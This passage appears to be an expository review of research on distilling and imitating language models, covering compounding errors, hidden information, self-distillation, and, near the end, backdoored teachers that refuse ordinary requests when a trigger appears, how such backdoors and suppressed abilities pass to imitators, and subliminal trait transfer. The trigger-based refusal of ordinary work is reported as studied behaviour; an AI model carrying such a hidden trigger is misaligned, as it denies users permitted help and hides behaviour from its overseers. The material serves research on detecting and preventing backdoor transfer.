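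After an early mistake, an imitator can reach a wrong answer through steps that a good teacher would also take. If the imitator copies 17 as 71 and then writes "71 + 5 =", the teacher will also predict 76, because the arithmetic after the copying error is correct.

The teacher's limitations do not fully explain why it agrees with the imitator in wrong answers. Ma repeated the test on 1,033 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The imitator now got 87% of its answers right, but tokens in wrong answers where the two agreed still made up 14.76% of all tokens. A teacher that can solve a problem from the start may still give scores that don't show where another model's solution went wrong.

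Knowing that the final answer is wrong doesn't help much in finding the slip either, because that label applies equally to every token. A correct step before the slip and a consistent step after it can have the same token score and the same final result. Ma tried training on all the answers, training only on the right ones, and adding a term that favoured right over wrong answers to the same problem. None of these consistently reduced agreement inside wrong answers, though each was run only twice. Finding the slip would require more information, such as a label for each step or the teacher's attempts to finish the solution from different points.

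### The few positions that decide an answer

Rare disagreements can still determine the result. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter teacher write answers together. The smaller model wrote by default, and the teacher supplied the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and always finite.

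On 40 competition problems with eight attempts at each, the small model alone was right 14.4% of the time and the teacher 60.6%. When the teacher wrote 9.2% of the tokens, the pair was right 60.3% of the time. Choosing the teacher's positions by uncertainty was less effective. The pair scored 50.0% when the teacher took over where the small model's predictions were uncertain, and 37.2% when it took over where its own were. Predictions can be uncertain where several wordings would work equally well, so uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that the choice matters.

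This result can be reconciled with Ma's finding that disagreement is only slightly more common in wrong answers, because Ma measured disagreement in finished answers, while Peng and colleagues replaced tokens as the model wrote the answer. Some disagreements are harmless, such as a different notation or another valid method, so a disagreement in a finished answer does not show that the answer is wrong. Peng and colleagues let the teacher choose the token at every strong disagreement, which changed the harmful tokens along with the harmless ones. Each correction also came before the error could affect the rest of the answer, so the later agreement was on a better solution.

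The measures differ too. Ma looked only at the token the imitator wrote, and two models can give similar probabilities to that token while favouring different alternatives. Peng and colleagues compared the probabilities of up to 32 candidates at each position. Together, the results suggest that the strong disagreements include most of the decisive positions, along with many that are not decisive. The joint-writing evidence comes from one pair of models and 40 problems, so the 9% figure may not apply to other models or problems.

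Standard on-policy distillation can be least effective where the imitator and teacher disagree most. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while the imitator gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The imitator writes the right token only once in a thousand attempts, so it almost never receives the positive score. With these probabilities, reverse KL pushes up the right token about a hundred times less strongly than forward KL. After standard training, Peng and colleagues found fewer moderate gaps at the positions of strong disagreement, but the share with a gap of at least 0.8 rose from 3.8% to 4.5%. Adding forward KL at the 20% of positions with the most disagreement reduced that share to 2.8% and raised average accuracy on six tests from 31.6% to 33.4%.

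The teacher can also show the imitator how to recover. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each of the imitator's answers into short segments and finds the first where average disagreement with the teacher is high. The teacher rewrites the answer from the start of that segment, and the imitator learns the new ending by behavioural cloning. A 1.7-billion-parameter imitator trained this way reached 21% accuracy after about 70 updates, compared with 180 for standard on-policy distillation, although both methods finished near 22%.

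The method also helped agents that use tools, where a wrong action changes what the agent sees next. On coding tasks, its best result was an improvement of 4.1 percentage points. Across 23 experiments, He and colleagues found that takeovers tended to help if the teacher was much stronger than the imitator and could recover from the imitator's mistakes, and if the imitator could learn those recoveries. Too many or too few takeovers reduced the benefit.

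### A coding agent and its teacher

SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-smith*, shows the effects of copying only successful runs. The researchers put bugs into real Python projects and had a teacher model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to fix them by searching, reading and editing files and running tests. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on 5,016 of the successful runs.

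On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, the imitator solved 40.2% and the teacher 58.2%. Both used the same software to control the computer. Before training, the open model that became the imitator had solved about 7%.

The imitator learned to work much like the teacher. On problems that both solved, it took 24.8 steps on average, compared with the teacher's 25.6. When the agents stopped on their own, the imitator's solution was right 60% of the time and the teacher's 63%, so the imitator had also learned to tell fairly well when a problem was finished.

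*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by how often they took each type of action. No pair was closer than the imitator and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different generations of the same model family were about 0.52 apart. The imitator and its teacher also had the same most distinctive habit, creating a file and immediately running a test. The imitator used every type of action that the teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few of them.

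The imitator got stuck more often than the teacher. More than 25% of its runs contained a sequence of at least ten repeated actions, compared with fewer than 4% of the teacher's. Usually it was displaying one part of a file after another instead of searching for what it needed. Runs with such a sequence failed 89% of the time. In 53% of its failures, the imitator reached a limit on cost or number of steps, often before it had changed any code, which rarely happened to the teacher.

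The theory of compounding errors would predict this. The teacher rarely got stuck, and Yang and colleagues discarded its failed runs, so the training data had few examples of an agent escaping from a long, fruitless search. But the imitator was also a weaker model, and during the test it always took its most probable action, which may have made loops more likely. The imitator solved 31 problems after 40 steps or more, so length alone does not explain its failures.

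Repetition may also be a symptom of a deeper difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that simple changes to the control software could reduce it, but the imitator did not solve more problems. It probably repeated itself because it could not work out where the bug was.

Similarity to the teacher's habits was also a weak predictor of the imitator's success. The overlap between their patterns of tool use was 0.204 in the imitator's successful runs and 0.193 in its failed ones. Oderinwale suggests on this basis that imitating the teacher's procedure more closely could improve results, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

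## Imitating a teacher that has information the imitator lacks

An office assistant books meetings for a manager, who says in the corridor which day she wants. She chooses Tuesday 70% of the time and Thursday 30%. A model learns the job from the assistant's emails and bookings, so its training data includes each request but not the corridor conversation. Its loss is lowest when it books the two days in the same proportions as the manager chooses them, so a well-trained copy gets the day right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It could reach 70% by always booking Tuesday, or nearly 100% by asking the manager, but it never asks because the assistant it copies never had to.

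Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes this problem in general terms. An imitator that knows less than its teacher has to average over the possible values of the missing fact. Choosing an action from this average has the same result as guessing the fact and treating the guess as an observation, so the imitator copies the teacher's confidence without the knowledge that justified it.

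Gao's main worry is that this "fails silently". If developers forget to supply one relevant fact, the imitator gives no sign that anything is missing. A held-out test won't find the fault either, because the model in the example books each day exactly as often as the assistant does and is therefore a perfect copy by any measure that uses only the visible inputs. Gao connects the problem with the confident false statements that GPT-2 and GPT-3 often made, though the essay offers no experiment to separate this cause from others. Gao also expects more capable imitators to have the problem, since behavioural cloning never rewards them for matching their confidence to the information they have.

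An imitator can also know more than its teacher. It will then ask questions it can already answer, because the teacher needed to ask them, and make decisions as poor as the teacher's. Gao considers this less dangerous than knowing less, although it wastes effort and could lead developers to underestimate the model. The imitator and teacher can also differ in ability. An agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely, because it copies how often that person used one.

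### Treating a guess as evidence

An imitator often can't correct a wrong guess later, which makes the guess more harmful. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the teacher correctly learns that whenever the teacher opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

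The model then has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it did the teacher's, it assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, when the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The teacher's choice was evidence about the prize because the teacher's knowledge caused it, whereas the model chose at random. In causal notation, the model has used p(prize in box 1 | open box 1) where it needed p(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)).

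Over many steps, a delusion can grow stronger even when the evidence is against it. The researchers simulated a choice between five slot machines. The teacher plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.75/0.25 = 3. But an imitator that treats its own play as the teacher's also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds double, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

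In three runs of 20 rounds, an imitator of this kind settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. Another imitator learned only from the payouts, not from its own plays, and was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

A language model is in a similar position when it continues its own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering assistant guessing that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but its guess stays in the conversation, where it reads as if an informed person had written it, and the assistant soon mentions cheeseburgers again. They expect the effect to be small when the input reveals the hidden fact, for instance when the conversation includes the whole menu.

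Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-machine task for 2,000 steps. In one setting, the teacher chose the right machine 80% of the time and the feedback was wrong 30% of the time. The imitator trained only on recordings kept playing whichever machine it had picked first, so it was right in one run out of five. Each play multiplied the imitator's odds that the machine was the right one by 0.8/0.05 = 16, while negative feedback divided those odds by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

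Slight changes in the two error rates could turn this failure into success. The imitator also succeeded in more cases when the teacher made more mistakes, because an unreliable teacher's actions are weaker evidence of the hidden fact.

Hidden information is another cause of copycat behaviour in controllers. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot whose target speed only the teacher could see. The imitator could see only whether it was going too fast or too slowly, so it needed some memory to work out the target. But behavioural cloning performed worse when the imitator was given the last five steps. Unlike in de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, more varied recordings would not remove the error, because the imitator cannot see the true cause of the teacher's actions.

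### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Let h be everything the imitator sees, u the hidden information, and q(a | h, u) the probability that the teacher takes action a. The imitator's policy, π(a | h), cannot depend on u. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that the imitator with the lowest average KL divergence from the teacher is the one that matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the hidden information. If q̄(a | h) is that average, then for any imitator

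E[KL(q ‖ π)] = I(A; U | H) + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)]

This follows from splitting ln(q/π) into ln(q/q̄) + ln(q̄/π) and averaging each part. The second logarithm doesn't involve u, so averaging over u replaces q with q̄ and gives the last term, which training can reduce to zero. The first part averages to the mutual information between the action and the hidden information u, given h. This is how much an observer who already knows h would learn about u from the teacher's action. More data or a larger imitator would not reduce it. Information that the teacher has but doesn't act on adds nothing to it.

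Suppose the hidden information is one fair bit, which the teacher copies as its action. The teacher's probabilities are (1, 0) when the bit is 0 and (0, 1) when it is 1, so the best imitator uses (0.5, 0.5). Its loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, whichever value the bit has. An imitator that used (0.6, 0.4) would have an average loss of (0.511 + 0.916)/2, or about 0.714. Training could still remove the extra 0.020. If the teacher followed the bit only 90% of the time, its action would reveal less about the bit, and the irreducible loss would be 0.368 nats.

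A developer who looks only at single recorded actions can't tell this teacher from one that tosses a coin. For both teachers, the right prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss on those actions levels off at 0.693 nats. An imitator that makes this prediction copies the coin-tossing teacher perfectly, but its copy of this teacher is useless because its actions don't depend on the information it lacks.

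The averaging result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With reverse KL, the best imitator's distribution is proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. If the teacher would rule out an action under even one possible value of the hidden fact, the imitator never takes it.

#### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues construct a case in which a teacher always succeeds but its imitator learns nothing. The task is to write T identical binary digits. The imitator starts by choosing each digit with a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2 × (½)ᵀ = 2¹⁻ᵀ. With ten digits, it succeeds one time in 512.

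In training, the imitator writes a full string, and the teacher sees all of it before scoring each position. At every position, the teacher recommends the string's last digit. A teacher that wrote its own answer by this rule would repeat one digit T times and always succeed. But the imitator chooses the earlier digits before it has written the last one, and they don't help predict it. Averaged over the two possible last digits, the teacher's advice at each position gives each digit probability 0.5. The imitator already uses these probabilities, so training doesn't change its policy, and its success rate remains 2¹⁻ᵀ.

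The failure depends on where the teacher gives its advice. If the imitator instead learned by behavioural cloning from strings the teacher had written, it would see only strings of identical digits. It would pick the first digit at random, repeat it, and always succeed. The imitator would be treating its own first digit as the teacher's. Doing the same with its own actions ruins the slot-machine player, but it works here because either digit is acceptable as long as the imitator sticks to it.

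Feng and colleagues also show that a teacher's advice can still help after it is averaged over the hidden information. If the averaged advice moves probability towards actions that make the imitator more likely to succeed, a small enough step towards it improves the imitator. A teacher's own success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much it can teach.

### Showing the teacher the solution

In the work on image networks, self-distillation meant copying a network of identical design. Researchers on language models also use the name when one model serves as both teacher and imitator, with different inputs. Both receive a problem, but the teacher also receives its solution, which is called privileged information because the imitator can't see it. On-policy self-distillation is on-policy distillation with this better-informed copy as the teacher, so it needs no larger model.

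Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how such information changes a teacher's answers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help with 100 mathematical problems that it usually got wrong, and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

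| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of uncertainty words fell from 182.5 to 8.8 partly because the answers were shorter, but the model also used fewer of them per 1,000 tokens, about 5 instead of 14. A model given the solution has little need to check its steps or consider alternatives.

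The researchers then trained two copies of the model by behavioural cloning, each on 800 correct answers. The model had written one set unguided and the other guided by the full solution. The original model scored 54.79% on AIME24, a set of problems from an American school competition. The copy trained on unguided answers scored 51.04%, and the copy trained on guided answers scored 20.21%. On MATH500, an easier test, training on the guided answers reduced the score from 92.19% to 65.52%. Because both sets contained only correct answers, checking the final answers would not have shown which set was harmful.

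The guided answers were also about six times shorter, so this experiment doesn't show whether the loss of doubt caused the damage. To test that, Kim and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes the better of several sampled answers more likely. They added a penalty for each of the ten words, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, as in self-distillation, though by less. The researchers suggest that the effect was smaller because a model can express doubt in words that are not on the list. The experiment is good evidence that suppressing these words does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from losing the words themselves or the checking that usually follows them. A penalty on ten other common words would have been a useful control.

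In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the same researchers tested the opposite change. They took failed attempts by models that rarely expressed doubt, cut them off partway and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came nine-tenths of the way through, attempts continued without the sentence almost never reached it. The doubt did not have to be well founded. When reasoning models questioned a step without having found an explicit error, their reasoning up to that point was right about three times in four.

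#### Why the method helped in chemistry

In earlier experiments on chemistry questions, on-policy self-distillation had improved accuracy while shortening the answers and removing many of the same words. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematical set has 14,000 training problems, and the test problems come from other sources.

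They checked this by varying the number of math problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen competition problems, it lowered the model's score in every case, and the drop was largest when there were few training problems.

The mutual-information formula suggests a reason. If the questions are repetitive, the imitator can learn to predict most of the solution's information from the question, so little of it remains hidden. On an unfamiliar problem, the imitator has the teacher's confident style without the information in the solution. The comparison between chemistry and mathematics can't establish this alone, since the subjects differ in many other ways, but the experiment that varied the number of problems kept the model and subject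 the same.

### Failed attempts and larger models

In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) tested where in the imitator's attempts having the solution helps the teacher. They cut these attempts off at points from 10% to 90% of their length and had the same model continue, with or without extra information. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

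| Original attempt | Information given | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Full solution | 77% | 67% |
| Failed | Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Failed | None | 37% | 50% |
| Failed | Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% |
| Correct | Full solution | 99% | 99% |
| Correct | None | 95% | 97% |

The teacher's advantage was almost entirely on failed attempts. It came from the content of the solution, since giving the teacher the solution to another problem didn't help. Hossain and colleagues found that about 70% of the attempts used in ordinary self-distillation never reached a correct answer, often because they hit the length limit first. Most of the training therefore used attempts on which the teacher relied most on information the imitator would never have.

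The advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 percentage points in the smaller model to 17 in the larger one. The larger model recovered more often without help but less often with the solution. Its failed attempts may have been on harder problems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of size. The benefit of ordinary self-distillation also shrank over the same range. It raised the average score on three competitions by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

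Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, looked for the behaviour Gao had predicted, in which a model acts as if it had seen the missing information. They counted answers in which the imitator asserted an unsupported result and built a derivation as though it already knew that result. Averaged over five model sizes, these rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, while the average score on three competitions fell from 59.56% to 53.24%. Fewer than 0.4% of answers contained such claims, so they can't account for the six-point fall. They are better read as evidence of a wider change, in which the model also checks its work less in answers with no obvious unsupported claim.

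### Changing what the teacher and imitator see

One remedy is to remove the difference in information. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaving the teacher unchanged and training the model in a role where it could also see a complete answer, the one it was predicting. Late in training, the model made 45% fewer unsupported claims than one trained with ordinary self-distillation, and it scored 6.22 points higher. Its score was almost the same as before training, so the change prevented damage but taught the model little. Their full method adds training to connect this role with the one in which the model sees only the problem. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method beat ordinary self-distillation by an average of 2 points across six tests.

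Giving the teacher and the imitator the same hints can also teach the imitator to rely on them. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a separate, stronger teacher and gave hints to the teacher, the imitator or both. When only one had hints, the imitator improved faster at first but later got worse. When both had them, the imitator ended up improving less than it did with on-policy distillation without hints.

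The researchers therefore used the shared hints only to measure the two models. If teacher and imitator still give a token very different probabilities when both have the hints, the gap must come from a difference in ability, which the imitator can learn to close. When they left out the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps, training produced only about half the usual improvement after 100 steps, while leaving out a random 20% made almost no difference. Their method has the imitator follow the teacher most strongly on the tokens with large gaps, and it beat ordinary on-policy distillation by an average of 7.5 points across eight language model tests.

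Developers can also show the teacher something less revealing than the solution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review the field and conclude that privileged information helps only if the imitator could reconstruct it from what it sees when deployed. They take the idea from robotics. In one driving system, the teacher knew the exact position of every object around the car. The imitator had only a camera but could still learn to drive, because the camera image showed where the objects were.

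For language models, the review cites a comparison by Yu and colleagues on a set of exam questions. The imitator scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints for each step without the worked calculations. The imitator could learn to work out for itself which method a hint would suggest. But this comparison used a stronger teacher, and Robert and Qader report that in strict self-distillation the final answer alone had little effect. They also cite work in which the same information harmed reasoning models and helped models that had learned only to follow instructions.

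Hossain and colleagues changed both what the teacher sees and which attempts the model trains on. Their method samples eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. Instead of the solution, the teacher sees another of the model's attempts, usually one that did not reach the right answer. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it beat ordinary self-distillation by 3.05 points. The method also takes more compute. At each training step, the model wrote 512 attempts, eight for each of 64 problems, and learned from at most 32 of them.

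Dropping all failed attempts may waste useful lessons. Feng and colleagues keep them, but first train the teacher to continue them successfully while staying close to what the imitator would write. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter imitator averaged 48.4% on three competitions, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation. It reached 44.9% with only correct attempts and 45.9% with only failed ones. Their teacher sees the solution and the imitator's whole attempt, neither of which the imitator could reconstruct, so Robert and Qader's rule seems too strict. According to the formula, hidden information can still improve the advice that remains after averaging, as long as the teacher doesn't need that information to make the advice work.

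These studies don't show which remedy is best. Robert and Qader point out that an AIME test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a single-attempt score by more than three points. The papers discussed above reduce this noise by averaging over several attempts, but their baselines also differ. Ordinary self-distillation gained about four points over the original model in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but lost six points over the course of training in Wu and colleagues'.

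### Letting the imitator gather evidence

In some tasks the imitator can work out the missing fact for itself. Swamy and colleagues study tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run and later observations gradually reveal it. They prove that an imitator trained on its own actions can eventually match the teacher's average performance if it can recover from early mistakes and its error in matching the teacher shrinks toward zero. For an imitator trained only on recordings, the guarantee depends on the sum of all its errors, including early ones, and in some tasks its performance never matches the teacher's. In their experiments with simulated robots, adding memory harmed imitators trained by behavioural cloning but not those trained with DAgger. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden facts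 that change during a run.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure for the same purpose, called counterfactual teaching. As in DAgger, the imitator chooses the actions, and the teacher, who knows the hidden fact, gives the action it would have taken at each step. Because the imitator chose its actions without knowing the fact, it learns to treat only their results, not the actions themselves, as evidence about the fact.

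The imitator needs the teacher here for a different reason than in DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that asking the teacher has no general advantage if the imitator can represent the teacher's policy. In this setting no imitator can represent it, however large, because the policy depends on an input the imitator doesn't receive.

Recordings can't replace the teacher in this procedure. If the teacher in a recording played machine 2 and the imitator picks machine 4, the recording doesn't show what machine 4 would have paid. Another recording may begin with machine 4, but the best machine may have been a different one in that run. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. A developer using only recordings would need assumptions about what the hidden fact could be, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues knew of no general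 way to build these into training.

Even an imitator trained in this way might not ask questions. It behaves as if it guessed the hidden fact based on the current evidence and then did what the teacher would do if the guess were true. This works with slot machines because every play produces evidence. In the office example, the assistant knows the day and would never recommend asking the manager, so an imitator that follows the assistant's advice at every step won't ask. It can learn the day only if something it does for another reason reveals the answer.

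A reward can make asking worthwhile. Gao expects reinforcement learning to push a model towards the right level of confidence, since both overconfidence and needless caution reduce its reward. Kim and colleagues' results with GRPO are consistent with this. When an 8-billion-parameter model answered without extended reasoning, GRPO rapidly increased its use of uncertainty words. When the same model reasoned at length and used more of these words than it apparently needed, GRPO reduced their use, and accuracy on unseen problems stayed about the same. But the researchers only counted words and did not test whether the model expressed doubt when it was more likely to be wrong.

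A model may also learn to exploit errors in the reward. Developers often limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original imitator, but Gao notes that such a penalty discourages a useful correction to the model's confidence as much as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

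## Teacher behaviour that the training data do not show

An imitator may have no evidence about part of its teacher's behaviour, even if it receives the same inputs as the teacher, because some situations never occur in the training data. For example, two teachers might behave identically except that one refuses any request containing a certain odd phrase. If the phrase never appears in training, the imitator can't learn which teacher it is copying, however large it is or however long it trains.

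Randomizing between refusing and complying doesn't help either. If the imitator refuses requests containing the phrase with probability r, its total variation distance on those requests is 1 − r from the refusing teacher and r from the other. The two distances add to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

The argument assumes that the two teachers behave identically everywhere else, but real networks may not. Training a network to refuse in one situation changes weights that it also uses in others, so its probabilities elsewhere may shift slightly. An imitator might pick up these shifts, depending on how much of the teacher's output it receives. Where the data contain no trace of them, the imitator's behaviour depends on its training objective and starting weights.

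Imitators with nearly the same outputs can still differ because of their starting weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained two imitators, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to match the teacher's probabilities on text in both languages. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers then trained the teacher and both imitators on Korean, the imitator that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the other two models.

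### Backdoors

Two studies from late 2026 examine teachers with a backdoor that makes them refuse ordinary requests when a trigger is present. One of them, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), trained the imitators without any triggered examples. The teachers, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion, refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. The imitators were the same two models without the backdoor and a smaller model from each family.

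The imitators learned either from 3,000 ordinary questions or from 3,000 number sequences. With each set, some trained on the text the teacher wrote and others on its probabilities for the next token. Averaged over four triggers, the imitators trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% they refused before training. Those trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. This table shows the results on ordinary questions for the trigger that passed on most strongly.

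| Imitator | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

With the other three triggers, imitators trained on probabilities for the same questions refused between 6.5% and 46% of the time. The trigger in the table resembled the training questions more than the others did, which may explain the difference. Most of the figures come from a single training run.

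The teacher's full probabilities can reveal a change that its text almost never shows. Suppose the teacher normally opens one in a million ordinary answers with an apology, and a backdoor raises that rate to one in 100,000. A set of 3,000 answers will probably contain no such apologies, but the teacher's probabilities show the change in every answer.

The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the imitators refused in their own words. A search for the exact sentence gave 0% for every imitator, including one that refused 85.5% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues detected the paraphrased refusals by having another language model judge each answer.

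#### Separating inheritance from learning

If the training data do contain triggered examples, an imitator can learn the backdoor from them without inheriting anything from its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated learning from inheritance by training several imitators on the same 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. One kind of imitator learned from the teacher's text and probabilities, and another from its text alone. A third kind had no teacher and learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and from the fixed refusal on the triggered ones.

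A model's selectivity is the share of requests it refuses when they contain the exact trigger, minus the average share it refuses when they contain one of six other strings of the same length. A model that refuses 95% of the time with the trigger and 44% with the other strings has a selectivity of 0.51. Each row of the table gives averages over three teachers.

| Model family | Position of trigger | Teacher | Imitator of the teacher | Imitator with no teacher |
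|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End of request | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | End of request | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | End of request | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama and Gemma models learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, so their refusals are poor evidence of inheritance. The Qwen imitator, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher. It reached a selectivity of 0.40 from the teacher's text alone, even though its training data differed from that of the imitator with no teacher only in the 2,850 ordinary answers; the triggered examples were identical. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier for a small model to fit than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual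 examples.

The training examples also determined where in a request the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it was in the middle, while their imitators refused only 10% to 14% of the time.

When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts from the training data, every imitator's selectivity was within 0.004 of zero. This seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues' result, since the imitators still had the teacher's probabilities. But Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal, a test that all of Mansurov and colleagues' imitators would have failed. Sumit and colleagues' imitators were also all smaller than their teachers, and half of their training loss came from the sampled text. Mansurov and colleagues did not measure selectivity against other strings, so some of their imitators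 may have been reacting to any unusual insertion. A test that counted paraphrases and included control strings could show how much the two results differ.

### Suppressed abilities

Developers sometimes want an imitator to lack an ability its teacher has. Unlearning trains a model to stop using an unwanted ability while keeping its others. The unwanted ability usually remains in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues tested whether it also survives in a new model trained to imitate the one that underwent unlearning.

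In one of two small test cases, a bilingual model had to lose its Korean and keep its English. In the other, a model had to lose multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction. The researchers tried three unlearning methods. One increases the model's loss on the unwanted material, another makes its predictions on that material as uncertain as possible, and the third disrupts its internal representations of it. They then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the suppressed model's probabilities on unlabelled training text.

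To see how much of the ability was left, the researchers trained every model on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates and used the fastest recovery as the result. The imitator relearned the ability more slowly than the suppressed model it had copied, in both test cases and with all three methods. Some imitators were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on data that never contained the unwanted material.

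The improvement was smallest in arithmetic with the third method, where the suppressed model was a poor teacher. It solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems but still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. With the second method, the suppressed model solved 80% and 1.3%, respectively.

Training a fresh network costs much more than ordinary unlearning, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the imitator from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

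damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

α sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the size of the random part. A larger α made the ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

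The method was less successful when the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from a larger existing model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. It slowed relearning but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small amount of distillation text, which was only 0.015% of the size of Gemma's original training set.

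### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits reach an imitator through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a second copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy names cats more often than it did before this training.

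The effect can be large. When Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues asked imitators of a cat-loving teacher which animal they loved, 42% of the answers named a cat, compared with 8% for the original model (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026).

#### The explanation from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theory is that learning from a teacher's outputs moves an imitator's weights towards the teacher's if both models started from the same weights (summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

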